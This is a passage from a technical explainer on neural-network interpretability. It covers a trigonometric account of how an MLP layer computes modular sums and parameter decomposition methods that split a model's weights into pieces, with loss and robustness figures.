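The neuron then adds to the score of each possible answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(2\varphi_i - \omega c)$. With many neurons at different phases, the total approximates an integral:

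$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(\tfrac{s}{2}-\varphi)\big)\cos(2\varphi - \omega c)\,d\varphi \;=\; \tfrac23\,|r|\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $p$, so the correct answer gets the highest score. If $r$ is close to zero, this frequency contributes little and the answer depends mostly on the other frequencies.

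The formula also explains why the layer needs many neurons. With 12 evenly spaced phases, the sum differs from the integral by at most about 7 percent of the integral's largest value, and with 50, by at most about 0.4 percent.

This is close to a full account of an MLP layer. It gives the role of each neuron and the rule the neurons carry out together, and it predicts the size of the error. A transcoder that learned a lookup table of sums would miss this rule. Yip and colleagues also bounded the layer's error from its weights, in time proportional to the number of weights and without running every input. The account is still approximate, because the real phases are unevenly spaced and the neurons don't follow the formula exactly.

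The method hasn't scaled because this case had unusual advantages. Earlier researchers had found that such models use trigonometry, we know the right answer to every input, and most of the neurons follow one formula. An MLP layer in a language model handles many unrelated features, and nobody can write down the function it is supposed to compute. Researchers could instead try to prove a limit on how far a simplified layer departs from the original, but the proof would have to cover an enormous range of texts, and the worst-case errors would grow through every later layer. They would also need to find a new formula for each kind of computation.

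### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts that add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it trains components to sum to the original network while using only a few of them on each input. Each component is as large as the network itself, so 10,000 components for a network of 28 million parameters would contain 280 billion parameters.

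Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a cheaper version, stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

A piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For example, a matrix that writes three features into two neurons along the 120-degree directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ splits into three pieces:

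$$W = w_1 e_1^\top + w_2 e_2^\top + w_3 e_3^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is the input direction of feature $i$. When only the first feature is present, the other two pieces multiply zero, and removing them changes nothing.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition has recovered the right parts in toy models with known mechanisms, including parts in superposition and parts with more than one dimension. Earlier researchers also used it to find a toy transformer's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

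Bushnaq and colleagues went further in 2026, decomposing all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into pieces. A separate network estimates each piece's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies every piece by a number between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 0 can therefore be present, absent or partly present. Some of the multipliers are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible.

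Removing the unimportant pieces in many different combinations catches mistakes that removing them all at once would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. The test also guards against lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text and reproduce each text's predictions perfectly with only that text's piece switched on, but switching on other texts' pieces as well would spoil the predictions.

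The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 were important on a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column shows how far through training the model had the same loss, as a share of its full training.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
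| Important pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

"Nothing left out" is true only in a limited sense. The pieces don't sum exactly to the weights, and the method treats the remainder as one more component, which training keeps small. Leaving out the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01. But an explanation of a particular prediction uses only the important pieces, and keeping only those raises the loss by at least 0.23.

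Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures favorably with Gao and colleagues' 10 percent for GPT-4, but this measure favors smaller models. A comparison with transcoders on the same model is more informative. With all four MLP layers replaced, the decomposition gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active parts. But the decomposition was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead.

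The decomposition also fails a longer adversarial search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of these pieces drastically change the predictions.

It's unclear how serious this is. Thousands of unused pieces can each cause a little interference, and a search can find the rare combination in which the interference adds up. Small errors can add up in the same way in worst-case proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would rule out some short and useful explanations, and suggest requiring robustness only to changes that researchers might realistically make. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think their method should be able to achieve considerably more.

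The number of pieces in use is more encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times that of their main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live latents in transcoders rose almost in proportion to width. (They used a stricter definition of "in use" here than for the figure of 10,000.) The stable number is good evidence that the decomposition avoids feature splitting, but it can still be wrong, since some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was positive or negative along the direction they read.

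In an MLP layer, a list of pieces also leaves the nonlinearity unexplained. Suppose one piece adds −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another adds 1.5. Together they give an activation of 0.5, but separately they would give 0 and 1.5, so their separate effects don't add up to their combined effect. Bushnaq and colleagues can graph which pieces influence one another on a given prompt, but computing the output from these graphs still requires the original model. Their early results suggest that pieces interact at neurons more simply than they might have, which the researchers call encouraging but far from conclusive.
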